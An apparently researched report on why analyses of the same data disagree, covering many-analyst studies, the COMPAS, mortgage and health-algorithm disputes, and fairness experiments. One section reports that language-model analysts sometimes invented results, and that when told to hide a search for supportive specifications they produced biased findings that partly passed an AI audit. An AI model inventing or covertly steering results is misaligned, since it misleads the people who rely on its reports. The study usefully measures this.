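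The median odds ratio across the 486 estimates was 1.28, close to the teams' median of 1.31, and all the estimates were above 1. The standard deviation was 0.06, compared with 0.45 for the 29 teams' estimates. Controlling for club had the largest effect of any choice, lowering the estimate by 0.12 on average.

A clear question does seem to narrow the spread of results, but by less than the contrast between 0.06 and 0.45 suggests. The standard deviation of 0.45 falls to about 0.18 without two teams that had very imprecise estimates of about 2.9. The 486 models also share one prepared data set, one type of regression and one way of calculating standard errors, all of which varied among the teams. The ten teams that the sociologists were sure had studied discrimination may be a better comparison. Their standard deviation was 0.10, although their results were already public when the sociologists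 classified them. The sociologists also point to an independent reanalysis that allowed many more mathematical forms and found a similarly narrow distribution.

Confusion between the raw gap and discrimination may not have caused much of the original spread. One of the 486 models controls only for the number of matches, so it measures the raw gap, and its estimate falls in the same narrow range as the others. In these data, the questions about the raw gap and about discrimination have similar answers. More of the disagreement probably came from the teams that were predicting or exploring, and from differences in statistical technique. The sociologists thought that ordinary peer review would have removed many of the stranger analyses, and many teams had said that they would never have submitted theirs to a journal. But the experts who rated the analyses in the original experiment did not single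 out those with unusual results.

Holding the question constant also did not increase agreement about statistical significance. Of the 486 models, 68% gave a significant result, compared with 69% of the teams earlier. The estimates were closer together, but many were still near the significance threshold, so an auditor who relied on that threshold would have been about as likely as before to reach a different conclusion than a colleague.

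### How a consistent answer can be wrong

The sociologists did not believe that their consistent estimate measured discrimination. The file does not record how many minutes each player played, in which season he received a card, or how often he fouled. If any of these differs by skin tone, all 486 models could be wrong in the same direction.

The sociologists calculated how strong an unmeasured variable would have to be to change the result. Starting from a typical model, with an odds ratio of 1.29 and a p-value of 0.019, they found that a variable with a correlation of 0.1 with skin tone and about 0.05 with red cards would make the estimate non-significant. Some variables in the file, such as the player's weight, were almost that strong, so an unmeasured one could well be strong enough. The sociologists also noted that darker-skinned players received fewer yellow cards, the referee's milder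 punishment, which is hard to reconcile with a general bias against them. They concluded that better data would very likely show no racial bias in red cards.

That conclusion goes further than the calculation supports. A p-value of 0.019 is fairly close to 0.05, so the missing variable would only have to reduce the test statistic by about a sixth for the result to lose significance. It would have to be much stronger to remove the gap altogether. The calculation shows that the result's significance is fragile, but not that fouls or playing time explain the gap.

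Missing variables are also a problem only for the claim about discrimination. A league could still use the raw gap to find out whether its darker-skinned players are sent off more often, but it would need more data to find out whether its referees are biased.

### A hundred published claims

The red-card data may have been unusually open to interpretation. Organisers of these experiments often choose questions on which they expect analysts to disagree. Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026) addressed this in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* by drawing a stratified random sample of 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018. They took one claim from each study and gave it, with the original data and article, to at least five analysts. The 457 analysts carried out 504 reanalyses.

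To compare the estimates, the researchers converted them where possible to Cohen's *d*, which expresses an effect in standard deviations. Only 34% of the reanalyses came within 0.05 of the original estimate, and 57% came within 0.20. The conclusions were more stable: 74% of the reanalyses supported the original claim, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect.

For 34 of the 100 claims, every analyst agreed with the original authors, and for 80 of them more than half did. If analysts had been equally likely to disagree with any claim, only about 22 claims would have had unanimous support from five analysts. Disagreement was therefore concentrated in certain claims, so the overall agreement rate of 74% is a poor guide to how robust any particular finding is.

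Claims from experiments were more robust than claims from observational data, where researchers record what happens without intervening. Nearly half of the experimental claims had unanimous support, compared with less than a third of the observational ones. The lower figure is more relevant to findings of disparity in hiring, lending or policing, which mostly come from observational data. Larger samples did not make claims more robust, and analysts who rated themselves as more expert were no closer to the original estimates.

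The reanalyses also tended to find smaller effects, with a mean of 0.49 compared with 0.73 in the original articles. Aczel and colleagues could not tell whether the original authors had preferred analyses that gave large effects or the new analysts had preferred ones that gave small effects. They also could not be sure that the two sets of analyses were equally good. The new analysts had read the original article, which may have drawn some of them towards its method, while others may have wanted to find something new. Five analysts also cannot cover every reasonable approach to a data set.

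Aczel and colleagues suspect that vague claims caused much of the disagreement, which is close to what the Munich sociologists had argued. But Aczel's team could not test this, because it did not compare vague and precise versions of the same claim.

### AI analysts with a fixed estimand

AI systems that can write and run code have made such experiments much cheaper. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran 4,946 analyses with four language models from 2025. In each run, an AI analyst received a data set, a hypothesis and an estimand, then chose its own method and wrote a report. The data came from the red-card file, an American election survey and a randomised trial of AI assistance for programmers. A separate AI auditor, which used one of the same four models, read the full record of each run and rejected about a third of the runs for faults such as invented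 results or the wrong estimand.

The 3,303 analyses that passed still varied widely. Estimates ranged from negative to positive in the survey data, which were used to test a hypothesis about television news and political opinions. The red-card and programming data showed similar patterns.

The researchers also varied the AI analysts' instructions. They gave some analysts neutral instructions, told some that the hypothesis was probably false and some that it was probably true, and asked others to search for the specification that best supported it. The most extreme instructions were to maximise the evidence for the hypothesis by any means and not to disclose this in the report. Depending on the data set, the share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under these instructions than when analysts were told the hypothesis was probably false.

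Most of that shift came from the instruction to search. Telling the analyst that the hypothesis was probably true or probably false made only a modest difference. Human analysts' prior beliefs had similarly made little difference in the red-card experiment. The auditor rejected 57% of the analyses under the most extreme instructions and just over 20% under the neutral, sceptical and favourable ones. Excluding the rejected analyses narrowed the gap in support but did not close it. A company that wants a favourable audit could rerun an AI analyst until it gets one, and some of the results would pass a check of their methods.

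### Whether a precise estimand narrows the spread

The AI analysts were all given the same estimand for the red-card data, an "adjusted" difference in the probability of a red card between dark-skinned and light-skinned players, but each analyst decided what to adjust for. By Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart's definition, an estimate adjusted only for position and one adjusted for position, club and age have different estimands. The analysts' disagreement therefore only appears to contradict the Munich sociologists, who had used causal reasoning to limit the controls, whereas Bertran and colleagues left them open.

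A second test by Bertran and colleagues supports the sociologists. AI analysts received the documented method of one human team from the red-card experiment and could depart from it for good reason. Their estimates clustered around the team's own, and the choices the team had not documented did not change the conclusion. The test covered only one team's analysis, but it shows that AI analysts can agree closely when the instructions are detailed enough.

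The programming trial is harder to explain this way. Random assignment removes most of the need for control variables, and the estimand was a specific ratio of completion times. Yet the analysts' instructions mattered most in this data set, where the gap was 66 points. A precise estimand reduces honest disagreement about what to measure, but an analyst determined to find a particular answer can still try different exclusions, transformations and significance tests.

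The pilot study in *When AI Analysts Disagree* (November 2026) measured how much a single choice can change a finding. In it, 150 AI agents separately tested six hypotheses about trading in an American stock-market fund between 2015 and 2024, including one about whether trading volume had changed. Agents that measured volume in dollars typically found that it had grown by 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it had fallen by 4.6% a year. The middle half of all the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points, but among agents that used the same measure it spanned no more than 0.25 points. Dollar volume can rise while share volume falls, so almost all of this disagreement came from an ambiguous question.

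For most of the other hypotheses, fixing the most important choice also narrowed the spread of results considerably. The exception was market efficiency, which has no single accepted measure. The most influential choice there explained only about 17% of the variation, and the results of agents that agreed on it often varied as much as those of the whole group. Measuring disparity can raise the same problem. If two auditors disagree because one uses the impact ratio and the other the equalized odds difference, they can resolve the disagreement by specifying the metric. But if they are trying to measure "fairness", they will find another choice to make each time they settle one.

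### Agreement and accuracy

Analysts can also come to agree for bad reasons. In the pilot study, written reviews from other AI agents barely changed the spread of the agents' estimates. When the agents then read the five highest-rated reports, many estimates converged, but largely because the agents copied what they had read. On trading volume, 87% of the agents that had measured it in dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. In the first round, before seeing any other reports, all 150 agents had fitted a trend line to the data. In an earlier experiment on similar questions, 58% of human teams had used an approach based on relative changes instead. The wording of the instructions may have encouraged the agents to fit a trend line, but whether or not it did, their agreement was not evidence that this was the better method.

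After the pilot, the researchers applied their system for listing and screening specifications to ten papers from a management journal. It reproduced all the original estimates, then ran 1,755 alternatives. The direction of the published effect usually held, but its statistical significance often did not. In two papers, none of the valid specifications supported the published conclusion. Five papers contained an explicit assurance that their own data contradicted, such as a statement that a certain choice made no difference. The ten papers were not a random sample, so these figures are weak evidence of how common such problems are.

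The researchers then repeated the exercise with another company's model and got the same overall verdict on six of the ten papers. Three of the four disagreements were about which significance test to use. In the fourth, the second model's proposals did not include a control for different trends in the groups. This one omission made the finding look much more robust, with 46% of specifications supporting the published conclusion, compared with 10% in the first assessment.

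Even a complete list of results could mislead someone who only counted them. For one of the ten papers, 91 of 192 specifications (47%) supported the published claim. But a separate check, designed to catch this kind of error, showed that 90 of those 91 also found an "effect" before the treatment had taken place, so they were probably picking up a difference that already existed between the groups.

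Experiments with many analysts measure how much reasonable people, or programs, differ when they analyse the same data. They cannot show which analyst is right, because the majority may share a mistake that a lone dissenter has spotted. Most also collect a single estimate from each team, which gives little idea of how much the team trusts it. *Subjective evidence evaluation survey for many-analysts studies* partly addresses this with an 18-item questionnaire, developed with 37 experts, on which each team rates the suitability of the research design and the strength of the evidence. The final survey in the red-card experiment had a similar purpose, and there the analysts' doubts about the cause were more informative than their odds ratios. Nobody who analysed that file, human or AI, knew how many minutes the players had played or how often they had fouled. Collecting those records would do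 more to show whether referees discriminate than repeatedly analysing the same file.

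## Disputed disparity findings reanalysed from real records

Similar disagreements have arisen over systems that influence who waits for trial in jail, who can buy a home and who receives extra medical care. In the three disputes below, researchers reanalysed the records with a different sample and metric for a criminal risk score, different control variables for mortgage denials, and a different outcome variable for a medical algorithm.

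### The COMPAS risk score

Northpointe (now Equivant) developed COMPAS, which scores defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to commit another crime. In Broward County, Florida, officials used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the county's scores from 2013 and 2014 and matched them to later criminal records. ProPublica counted people as reoffenders if police arrested them for a new crime within two years. It treated any score of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high, as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

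*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (ProPublica, 2016) concluded that the COMPAS score was biased against Black defendants, because its errors differed by race. Among people who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had a medium or high score. These are false positive rates, where a "positive" is bad for the person who receives it. Among people who did reoffend, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had a low score. These are false negative rates, or one minus the true positive rate. The equalized odds difference is therefore about 0.21.

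Northpointe preferred to compare positive predictive value, the share of people with a medium or high score who go on to reoffend. In ProPublica's data, this share was 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants, so a higher score meant roughly the same thing for both groups.

ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* disputed this, claiming that white defendants with higher scores were more likely to reoffend than Black defendants with higher scores. It relied on likelihood ratios, which were 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black. But a likelihood ratio measures how much a higher score raises the odds of reoffending above the group's starting level, and Black defendants started from a higher level. The claim was wrong, since 63% of Black defendants with higher scores reoffended, compared with 59% of white defendants with higher scores.

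Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016), applied the tests that psychologists use to look for bias in exams. They first checked whether the score ranked people equally well in both groups. A randomly chosen reoffender had a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender about 69% of the time among white defendants and 70% among Black defendants. They also found that race did not significantly help to predict reoffending once the score was known. They concluded that there was no evidence of racial bias. Yet their tables contain nearly the same gap that ProPublica had found, with false positive rates of 42% for Black defendants and 22% for white defendants in a somewhat smaller sample.

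Flores and his co-authors also objected to the cutoff. If only scores of 8 or more count as predictions of reoffending, the false positive rates fall to 14% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. The difference between the groups shrinks from 20 percentage points to 9, but the ratio grows from about 1.9 to 2.9. ProPublica had run the same check and, based on the ratio, called the disparity starker at the higher cutoff.

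Another objection was that Northpointe had designed these scales for people on probation or parole, whereas ProPublica had studied people awaiting trial. ProPublica answered that Broward County mainly used the score on people awaiting trial. ProPublica's test shows how the score treated the people the county applied it to, while checking whether it works as designed would take a test on probationers.

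### A sample with too many reoffenders

All of these analyses used data with a mistake in it. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found it by plotting the dates on which defendants were scored. ProPublica had collected criminal records up to 1 April 2016, so it could not follow anyone scored after 1 April 2014 for a full two years. It correctly dropped the people in this later group who had not reoffended, but it kept those who had. This added 998 reoffenders to a sample that should have contained 6,216 people. Without them, the overall rate of reoffending falls from 45.1% to 36.2%.

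The table compares the two groups before and after the correction, using Barenstein's counts.

| Measure | Original sample: Black / white | Corrected sample: Black / white | Gap in points: original / corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended | 51.4% / 39.4% | 42.8% / 30.2% | 12.1 / 12.6 |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% / 59.1% | 54.6% / 48.6% | 3.8 / 6.0 |
| False positive rate | 44.8% / 23.5% | 44.8% / 23.5% | 21.4 / 21.4 |
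| False negative rate | 28.0% / 47.7% | 27.9% / 48.8% | 19.7 / 20.9 |

ProPublica's main finding still holds after the mistake is corrected. The false positive rate cannot change, because it is calculated only from people who did not reoffend and the mistake added only people who did. The false negative rate could have changed, but the extra reoffenders had similar scores to the other reoffenders, with 62% scoring medium or high compared with 63%.

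Predictive value, the comparison Northpointe prefers, changes more. It falls in both groups, and the gap between them grows from about 4 percentage points to 6. A simple significance test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.05 before the correction and below 0.01 after it. Among defendants with higher scores, white defendants were less likely to reoffend than Black defendants, so this gap is in the opposite direction from the one ProPublica criticized.

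Barenstein found the mistake by checking how ProPublica had built the data file. Northpointe and Flores and his co-authors had reanalysed the data without noticing it. A multiverse analysis that varied the cutoffs and metrics would also have missed it, because every specification would have started from the same file.

### Why equal predictive value and equal error rates conflict

Northpointe and ProPublica each had a reasonable metric, but a score can rarely be equal on both. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why with one equation. Let *p* be a group's base rate, the share of its members who reoffend. Let PPV be the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates. Then

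FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

The equation comes from counting people. The score correctly flags a share 1 − FNR of the group's reoffenders. For each correct flag, there are (1 − PPV) / PPV false ones. The false positive rate is the number of false flags divided by the number of people who did not reoffend. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ.

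The table shows this for two invented groups of 1,000 people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend / do not reoffend | 500 / 500 | 300 / 700 |
| Flagged, and reoffend | 300 | 180 |
| Flagged, but do not reoffend | 200 | 120 |
| Positive predictive value | 300 / 500 = 60% | 180 / 300 = 60% |
| False negative rate | 200 / 500 = 40% | 120 / 300 = 40% |
| False positive rate | 200 / 500 = 40% | 120 / 700 = 17% |

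Group A has more reoffenders to flag, so at the same predictive value it also has more false flags. It has fewer non-reoffenders, so each is more likely to be falsely flagged.

According to *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017), the conflict disappears in only two cases, when the groups have equal base rates or when the score separates reoffenders from non-reoffenders perfectly. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) covers scores that have not been cut into two categories. Such a score is calibrated if people with the same score reoffend at the same rate whatever their group. If the base rates differ between groups, the average calibrated score must differ too.

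The equation shows that some of the imbalance in COMPAS was unavoidable, but it does not justify all of it. If predictive values and false negative rates were equal across groups, the corrected base rates would make the false positive rate for Black defendants 1.7 times the rate for white defendants, but it was actually 1.9 times. People can also reject equal predictive value as the requirement, and equally accurate models can have different gaps between groups.

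Defendants who would not reoffend have reason to care about the false positive rate, since it is their chance of being wrongly labelled high risk, while a judge who sees only the score needs to know how often people with that score reoffend. Critics of comparing error rates point out that a group with more people just above the cutoff will tend to have more false positives, even if each score corresponds to the same reoffending rate in both groups.

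Relying on predictive value is also questionable because "reoffending" in these data means a new arrest, and some people commit crimes without getting caught. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing. A score could then predict arrests equally well in both groups while exaggerating how much more crime Black defendants commit. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) notes how hard it is to find a valid stand-in for actual offending.

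Researchers still disagree about these data. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) uses three methods of causal inference to estimate the racial bias in them at 12% to 19%. All three methods use the same criminal records, so their agreement could reflect a shared bias, as with the red-card models.

### Mortgage denials and the choice of controls

The dispute over racial disparities in mortgage lending has mostly been about which factors to hold constant. US lenders must report the outcome of most mortgage applications along with each applicant's race. In the early 1990s, these reports showed that Boston lenders denied Black and Hispanic applicants 2.7 times as often as white applicants, but they didn't include applicants' debts or credit histories.

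*Mortgage Lending in Boston* (Munnell, Browne and colleagues, 1992), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, collected the missing information. On average, minority applicants had more debt, borrowed more relative to the value of the property and had weaker credit histories. After adjustment for these and other differences, the ratio fell from 2.7 to about 1.6. The added variables explained much of the gap, but race still appeared to matter.

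Critics replied that the data contained errors, that the regression still lacked important variables and that the terms of a loan might depend on the lender's decision. The Boston Fed's 1995 reply, *Mortgage Lending in Boston?*, maintained that race affected the chance of denial. In *The Color of Credit* (2002), the economists Stephen Ross and John Yinger reviewed the criticisms, reanalysed the data and concluded that none of these three problems could account for the gap. They left open the possibility that some of it came from differences in underwriting standards between lenders.

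Adding controls does not always improve an estimate. For example, one variable in the Boston data recorded whether the applicant's credit history met the lender's own guidelines. Adding it to the regression reduces the estimated effect of race, but this does not necessarily support the critics, because the lender supplied that judgement, possibly after deciding on the application. If lenders judged the same credit history more harshly when the applicant was Black, controlling for this variable would hide the discrimination, just as adjusting for biased panel ratings would in the hiring example.

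The government later began publishing more of the missing data, including applicants' debt payments relative to income and loan size relative to property value. *How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data* (Martinez, 2021), produced for the news organisation The Markup, used these data to analyse about 2.4 million applications from 2019 for conventional home-purchase loans, which the government does not insure. In a regression with 17 variables, the odds of denial were 1.8 times as high for Black applicants as for white applicants, 1.7 times for Native American applicants, 1.5 times for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants and 1.4 times for Latino applicants.

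Industry groups objected that the analysis left out credit scores, which lenders report but the government does not publish. They also objected that it excluded government-backed loans, which many applicants with low credit scores or small deposits use. The credit-score objection is more serious if the aim is to measure discrimination by lenders. Martinez acknowledged that no public analysis could control for the scores.

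Some less noticed choices also matter. The Markup left out withdrawn applications, although researchers and advocates told it that some lenders had tried to keep their denial rates low by delaying applications until people withdrew. It also combined Asian applicants with Pacific Islanders, who had a higher denial rate.

### Adding credit scores

In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Federal Reserve economists Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) used the confidential data to study almost 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019, including those for refinancing and government-backed loans. The data included applicants' credit scores and the recommendations of the automated underwriting systems that most lenders use. These systems are run for government-backed lending programmes and are not allowed to use race or neighbourhood, but lenders can overrule their recommendations.

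The table gives the difference from the white denial rate in percentage points.

| What the regression holds constant | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.1 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Software's recommendation | 4.3 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Recommendation, credit score, debt, loan-to-value ratio, income, lender, county and other details | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

More than three-quarters of the gap for Black applicants disappears. The gap for Asian applicants grows when the regression includes the software's recommendation, because Asian applicants were slightly less likely than white applicants to receive an unfavourable one. Adding controls therefore doesn't always shrink a disparity.

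The new data seem to be the main reason for the change. When Bhutta and his co-authors used only the variables available before 2018, they could explain little of the disparity. They also cite two recent studies that lacked credit scores and found gaps of about 7 to 10 points. The Markup's odds ratio can't be compared directly with these figures because it covers different loans and uses a different scale.

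The sample also affects the raw gap. Before the economists restricted the data to applications that had gone through the main underwriting systems, the gap between Black and white applicants was nearly 12 points. The adjusted gap was similar in both samples.

Bhutta and his co-authors compare their 2-point gap with the Boston study's gap of about 8 points and conclude that lenders now discriminate much less. That is plausible, because both analyses had detailed credit information. But the Boston study covered only one city, while theirs covered the whole country, and the two used different sets of variables.

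Even the 2 points may overstate unequal treatment by lenders. After the economists adjusted for everything they could observe, the software was still 1.5 points more likely to give Black applicants an unfavourable recommendation. Since the software could not consider race, it must have been responding to risk factors the economists could not observe, such as savings. The unexplained gap in lenders' decisions was 3.8 points among the strictest third of large lenders and 0.7 points among the least strict third, as one would expect if strict lenders put more weight on these unobserved risks. But this pattern doesn't rule out discrimination, because a lender that often overrules the software also has more opportunities to do so unfairly. The version published in 2025 also concludes that unobserved risks explain at least part of the remaining gap.

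### Controls that may carry discrimination

The 2-point figure estimates only how much race affects lenders' treatment of applicants with the same recorded risks. Bhutta and his co-authors exclude discrimination that affected those risks before the application. For instance, an employer's discrimination can leave someone short of money and behind on a debt, which lowers their credit score. Holding the score constant removes that harm from the estimate.

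Credit scores may also be less accurate for some groups than for others. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) ask whether flaws in the scores contribute to lending disparities. Two applicants with the same score may not be equally risky if one has a much thinner or less reliable credit record.

The lender can influence other controls directly. A loan officer who gives a Black applicant less help in documenting income makes that applicant's debts look larger relative to income. Bhutta and his co-authors looked for this by comparing the income borrowers reported in a survey with the lenders' figures, and found no sign that lenders understated minority borrowers' income more often. They did find that Black borrowers were much more likely to face processing delays that made them redo paperwork. The survey covered only people who had obtained a mortgage, so it cannot show whether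 similar problems caused others to be denied.

A regulator investigating whether a lender broke the law on equal treatment should still control for credit scores, so that it compares applicants with similar credit risk. A government that wants to know how much harder it is for Black families to get a mortgage should start with the raw gap, because low scores are part of the difficulty.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

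The third dispute was about what the algorithm should predict. Many US health systems use software to find patients with complex needs for programmes that offer extra help, such as more attention from nurses. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied one widely used product at a large hospital. The software ranked patients by how much their care was likely to cost in the coming year, and the hospital automatically identified the top 3% for its programme.

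Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, so the algorithm looked fair when cost was the outcome. But at the threshold for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory results, such as measures of blood pressure and diabetes, also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

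This happened because the health system spent about $1,800 less per person each year on Black patients than on other patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Barriers to care and lower trust in doctors are likely reasons. The algorithm correctly predicted this lower spending and therefore ranked Black patients as needing less help.

Obermeyer and his co-authors estimated how much this affected selection. They simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

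They also trained three models of their own on the same patient records, changing only the outcome each one predicted. Of the patients ranked highest by the model that predicted total cost, 14.1% were Black. The share was 21.0% for the model that predicted avoidable costs, such as emergency visits, and 26.7% for the model that predicted the number of active chronic conditions. Switching the outcome from total cost to chronic conditions therefore nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients among those who would be offered help.

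A programme meant to help people with complex health needs should not rank patients by spending if equally sick people receive unequal amounts of care. There are reasons to predict cost, since sick people tend to be expensive to treat, billing records are easy to obtain, and an insurer may run such a programme partly to save money. The count of chronic conditions also has problems. It depends on diagnosis, so it may miss illness in people who rarely see a doctor, and the sickest patients are not necessarily those who would benefit most from extra care.

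The finding led Obermeyer and his co-authors to work with the manufacturer on a version of the algorithm that combined predictions of health and cost, which reduced their measure of bias by 84%.

The choice of outcome affected both the model's design and its evaluation. The manufacturer trained the model to predict cost, and an auditor who also tested it against cost would have found little wrong. The hospital's medical records allowed a check against a closer measure of actual need, but no comparable record of undetected crime exists for COMPAS.

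### Errors, arbitrary choices and different estimands

ProPublica made an error in constructing its sample. An auditor who knows of such an error should correct it, report what changed and leave the faulty version out of any multiverse analysis.

The cutoff for a "higher-risk" COMPAS score was closer to an arbitrary choice. Northpointe's own guide gave ProPublica a reason to combine medium and high scores, but counting only high scores was also defensible. The Markup made a similar choice when it counted a metropolitan area as having a disparity only if the odds of denial were at least 50% higher. An auditor can vary such choices, but should give priority to any cutoff that a court or lender uses.

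Most of the important disagreements were about which quantity to estimate: predictive values or error rates, raw or adjusted denial gaps, and predicted cost or predicted illness. An auditor should report these quantities separately and explain which one the fairness claim depends on.

The right category for the missing credit scores depends on what the analysis measures. Leaving them out is legitimate when measuring the raw gap but a serious weakness when measuring unequal treatment by lenders.

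These three disputes cannot show how often a typical disparity finding would change on reanalysis, because they are not a representative sample. All three concern race in the United States, and researchers studied them closely because the stakes were high and they could obtain detailed records. Many companies keep the relevant data private. Movement Mortgage, for example, told The Markup that its own analysis did not show that it was twice as likely to deny Black and Latino applicants, but it gave no specifics that outsiders could check.

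## Controlled experiments on data preparation and model choice

In the disputes over COMPAS, mortgages and medical care, researchers often changed the sample, the variables and the metric together, so it is hard to say how much each change affected the findings. In a controlled experiment, researchers change one step, keep the others the same and compare the results. Most of the experiments below date from 2018 to 2024 and use small, conventional models on public datasets. They show which steps can matter, but their numbers are not estimates for systems in use today.

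### The income threshold

*Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) is the earlier work on UCI Adult's $50,000 income threshold. By then, more than 300 papers on algorithmic fairness had used the dataset, which comes from a 1994 census survey. The median income that year was $26,000. An income of $50,000 was at the 76th percentile for the whole population, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women.

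A standard logistic regression trained on these data classifies about 85% of people correctly overall, 91.4% of Black people and 92.7% of women. A rule that predicted "below $50,000" for everybody would be correct for about 76%, 88% and 89%, respectively. The model improves on that rule by about 9 percentage points overall and by less than 4 for either group, although an auditor who compared only accuracy might conclude that it works best for Black people and women.

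Ding and her co-authors rebuilt the dataset from the original census records, which give each person's actual income. They varied the income threshold from $6,000 to $70,000 and trained a new model at each value. The demographic parity gap and the gap in true positive rates both changed substantially, and they concluded that the $50,000 threshold often understates the disparity. *FETA* (2022), a paper on training fairer neural networks, uses a $30,000 threshold because Ding's experiments showed the most severe unfairness near that level.

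The threshold also affected how much equalising the groups' selection rates reduced accuracy, with a considerably larger reduction near $25,000 than near $50,000. At high thresholds, so few people counted as positive that the confidence intervals for true positive rates were too wide to compare methods usefully.

Moving the threshold changes the outcome variable and therefore the estimand. A lender or agency can justify a threshold by its eligibility rules, but UCI Adult is a benchmark and has no such rules.

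### Filling in missing values

Caton, Malisetty and Haas (2022), in *Impact of Imputation Strategies on Fairness in Machine Learning*, studied how imputation, or filling gaps in data with estimates, affects fairness. They used three datasets: UCI Adult, the COMPAS records and a set of German credit records. They deleted 1%, 5% or 10% of the values in randomly chosen columns, then filled the gaps using nine methods, such as inserting the column's average or copying from similar records. They trained three types of model on the filled-in data and repeated each combination 100 times.

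The imputation method and the type of model both had statistically significant effects on every fairness metric, while the amount of missing data usually did not. But with 208,800 results, even a trivial difference can be significant. The researchers' rankings of 33 combinations of model and imputation method, with 1 as the best, give a better idea of what mattered. When numerical columns had missing values, linear support vector classifiers (which separate two classes with a straight boundary) had average fairness ranks of about 6 to 9, and random forests (which combine many decision trees) had ranks of about 16 to 19. Changing the imputation method shifted the rank by three or four places, while changing the type of model could shift it by ten. The linear classifiers were fairer but predicted less well, with performance ranks of 15 to 17 compared with 8 to 10 for the forests.

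The direction of the effect is less clear. Caton and colleagues conclude that imputation made models less fair than complete data would have. But they also report that the gap in true positive rates tended to be closer to zero with most imputation methods than with complete data.

Deleting values at random is more likely to produce a mild case than the worst case the researchers hoped for, because it removes about the same share of information from every group. In real records, one group often has more missing values than another.

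*Auditing the Imputation Effect on Fairness of Predictive Analytics in Higher Education* (2021) compares imputing students' missing data with dropping the incomplete records. Imputation improved accuracy but increased measured unfairness for Black and Hispanic students with every model tested. The choice of imputation method made little difference. Imputation also kept more minority students in the data, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that imputation harmed them. Dropping incomplete records may have produced a smaller gap by leaving out some of the students the system served worst, as with the 60 incomplete applications in the hiring example.

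### Automated data cleaning

Companies that retrain models every night cannot check each record by hand, so they use software to correct the data. Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making*, evaluated 26,400 models on five datasets to see how automated cleaning affects fairness. They tested three kinds of cleaning: filling in missing values, replacing outliers (unusually high or low numbers), and reversing recorded outcomes that a program flagged as wrong.

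For each combination of dataset, model and cleaning method, the researchers compared 100 models trained with cleaning to 100 trained without it. They measured the gaps between groups in positive predictive value and in true positive rate. The table gives the share of comparisons in which cleaning significantly widened or narrowed each gap; in the rest, it made no significant difference.

| Cleaning step | Gap measured | Groups defined by one attribute: wider / narrower | Groups defined by two attributes: wider / narrower |
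|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Predictive value | 22% / 31% | 6% / 52% |
| Missing values | True positive rate | 37% / 15% | 22% / 28% |
| Outliers | Predictive value | 24% / 15% | 17% / 21% |
| Outliers | True positive rate | 49% / 4% | 33% / 1% |
| Recorded outcomes | Predictive value | 48% / 33% | 67% / 33% |
| Recorded outcomes | True positive rate | 5% / 81% | 0% / 100% |

These percentages measure how often a gap changed, not by how much. The last two rows are also based on few comparisons (21 for single attributes and 12 for pairs).

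Correcting recorded outcomes nearly always narrowed the gap in true positive rates, but it widened the gap in predictive value more often than it narrowed it. One common rule for detecting outliers flagged a large share of ordinary records, and cleaning with it harmed fairness in 50% of cases, compared with 25% for a rule based on standard deviations. Replacing outliers also reduced accuracy in nearly half the comparisons, so there was little reason to do it.

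For missing values, the gap in true positive rates widened more often than it narrowed when Guha and colleagues defined groups by one attribute, but narrowed slightly more often when they combined two. They take this as a reason to define groups carefully. But the two sets of results also cover different people. In the census data, the comparisons by race and sex include only white men and Black women. One of the five datasets has only one protected attribute, so it is missing from the two-attribute results.

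In these tests, the researchers also cleaned the missing values and outliers in the test data. Part of each effect may therefore come from this evaluation decision, and the experiment can't separate that part from the part caused by the change in the model.

Some blanks were correct, as in the census data, where people under 18 have no recorded occupation because the question does not apply to them. Replacing blank categories with a constant marker, which lets a model treat them as a separate category, improved fairness in 27 cases, compared with 22 for other methods. At least one cleaning method did not reduce fairness in 37 of 40 combinations of dataset, protected attribute, metric and type of error, but at least one improved both fairness and accuracy in only 17.

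Guha and her co-authors also found that a bug in the benchmark software they had adapted sometimes attached results to the wrong cleaning method. They fixed it and ran the whole experiment twice to check that the results matched. A multiverse analysis built on the faulty version could have attributed an effect to the wrong choice.

### Splitting the data and coding race

Researchers usually split their records at random, train a model on one part and test it on the other. *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2018) used ten such splits to compare several methods for reducing bias, with two-thirds of the records for training and one-third for testing.

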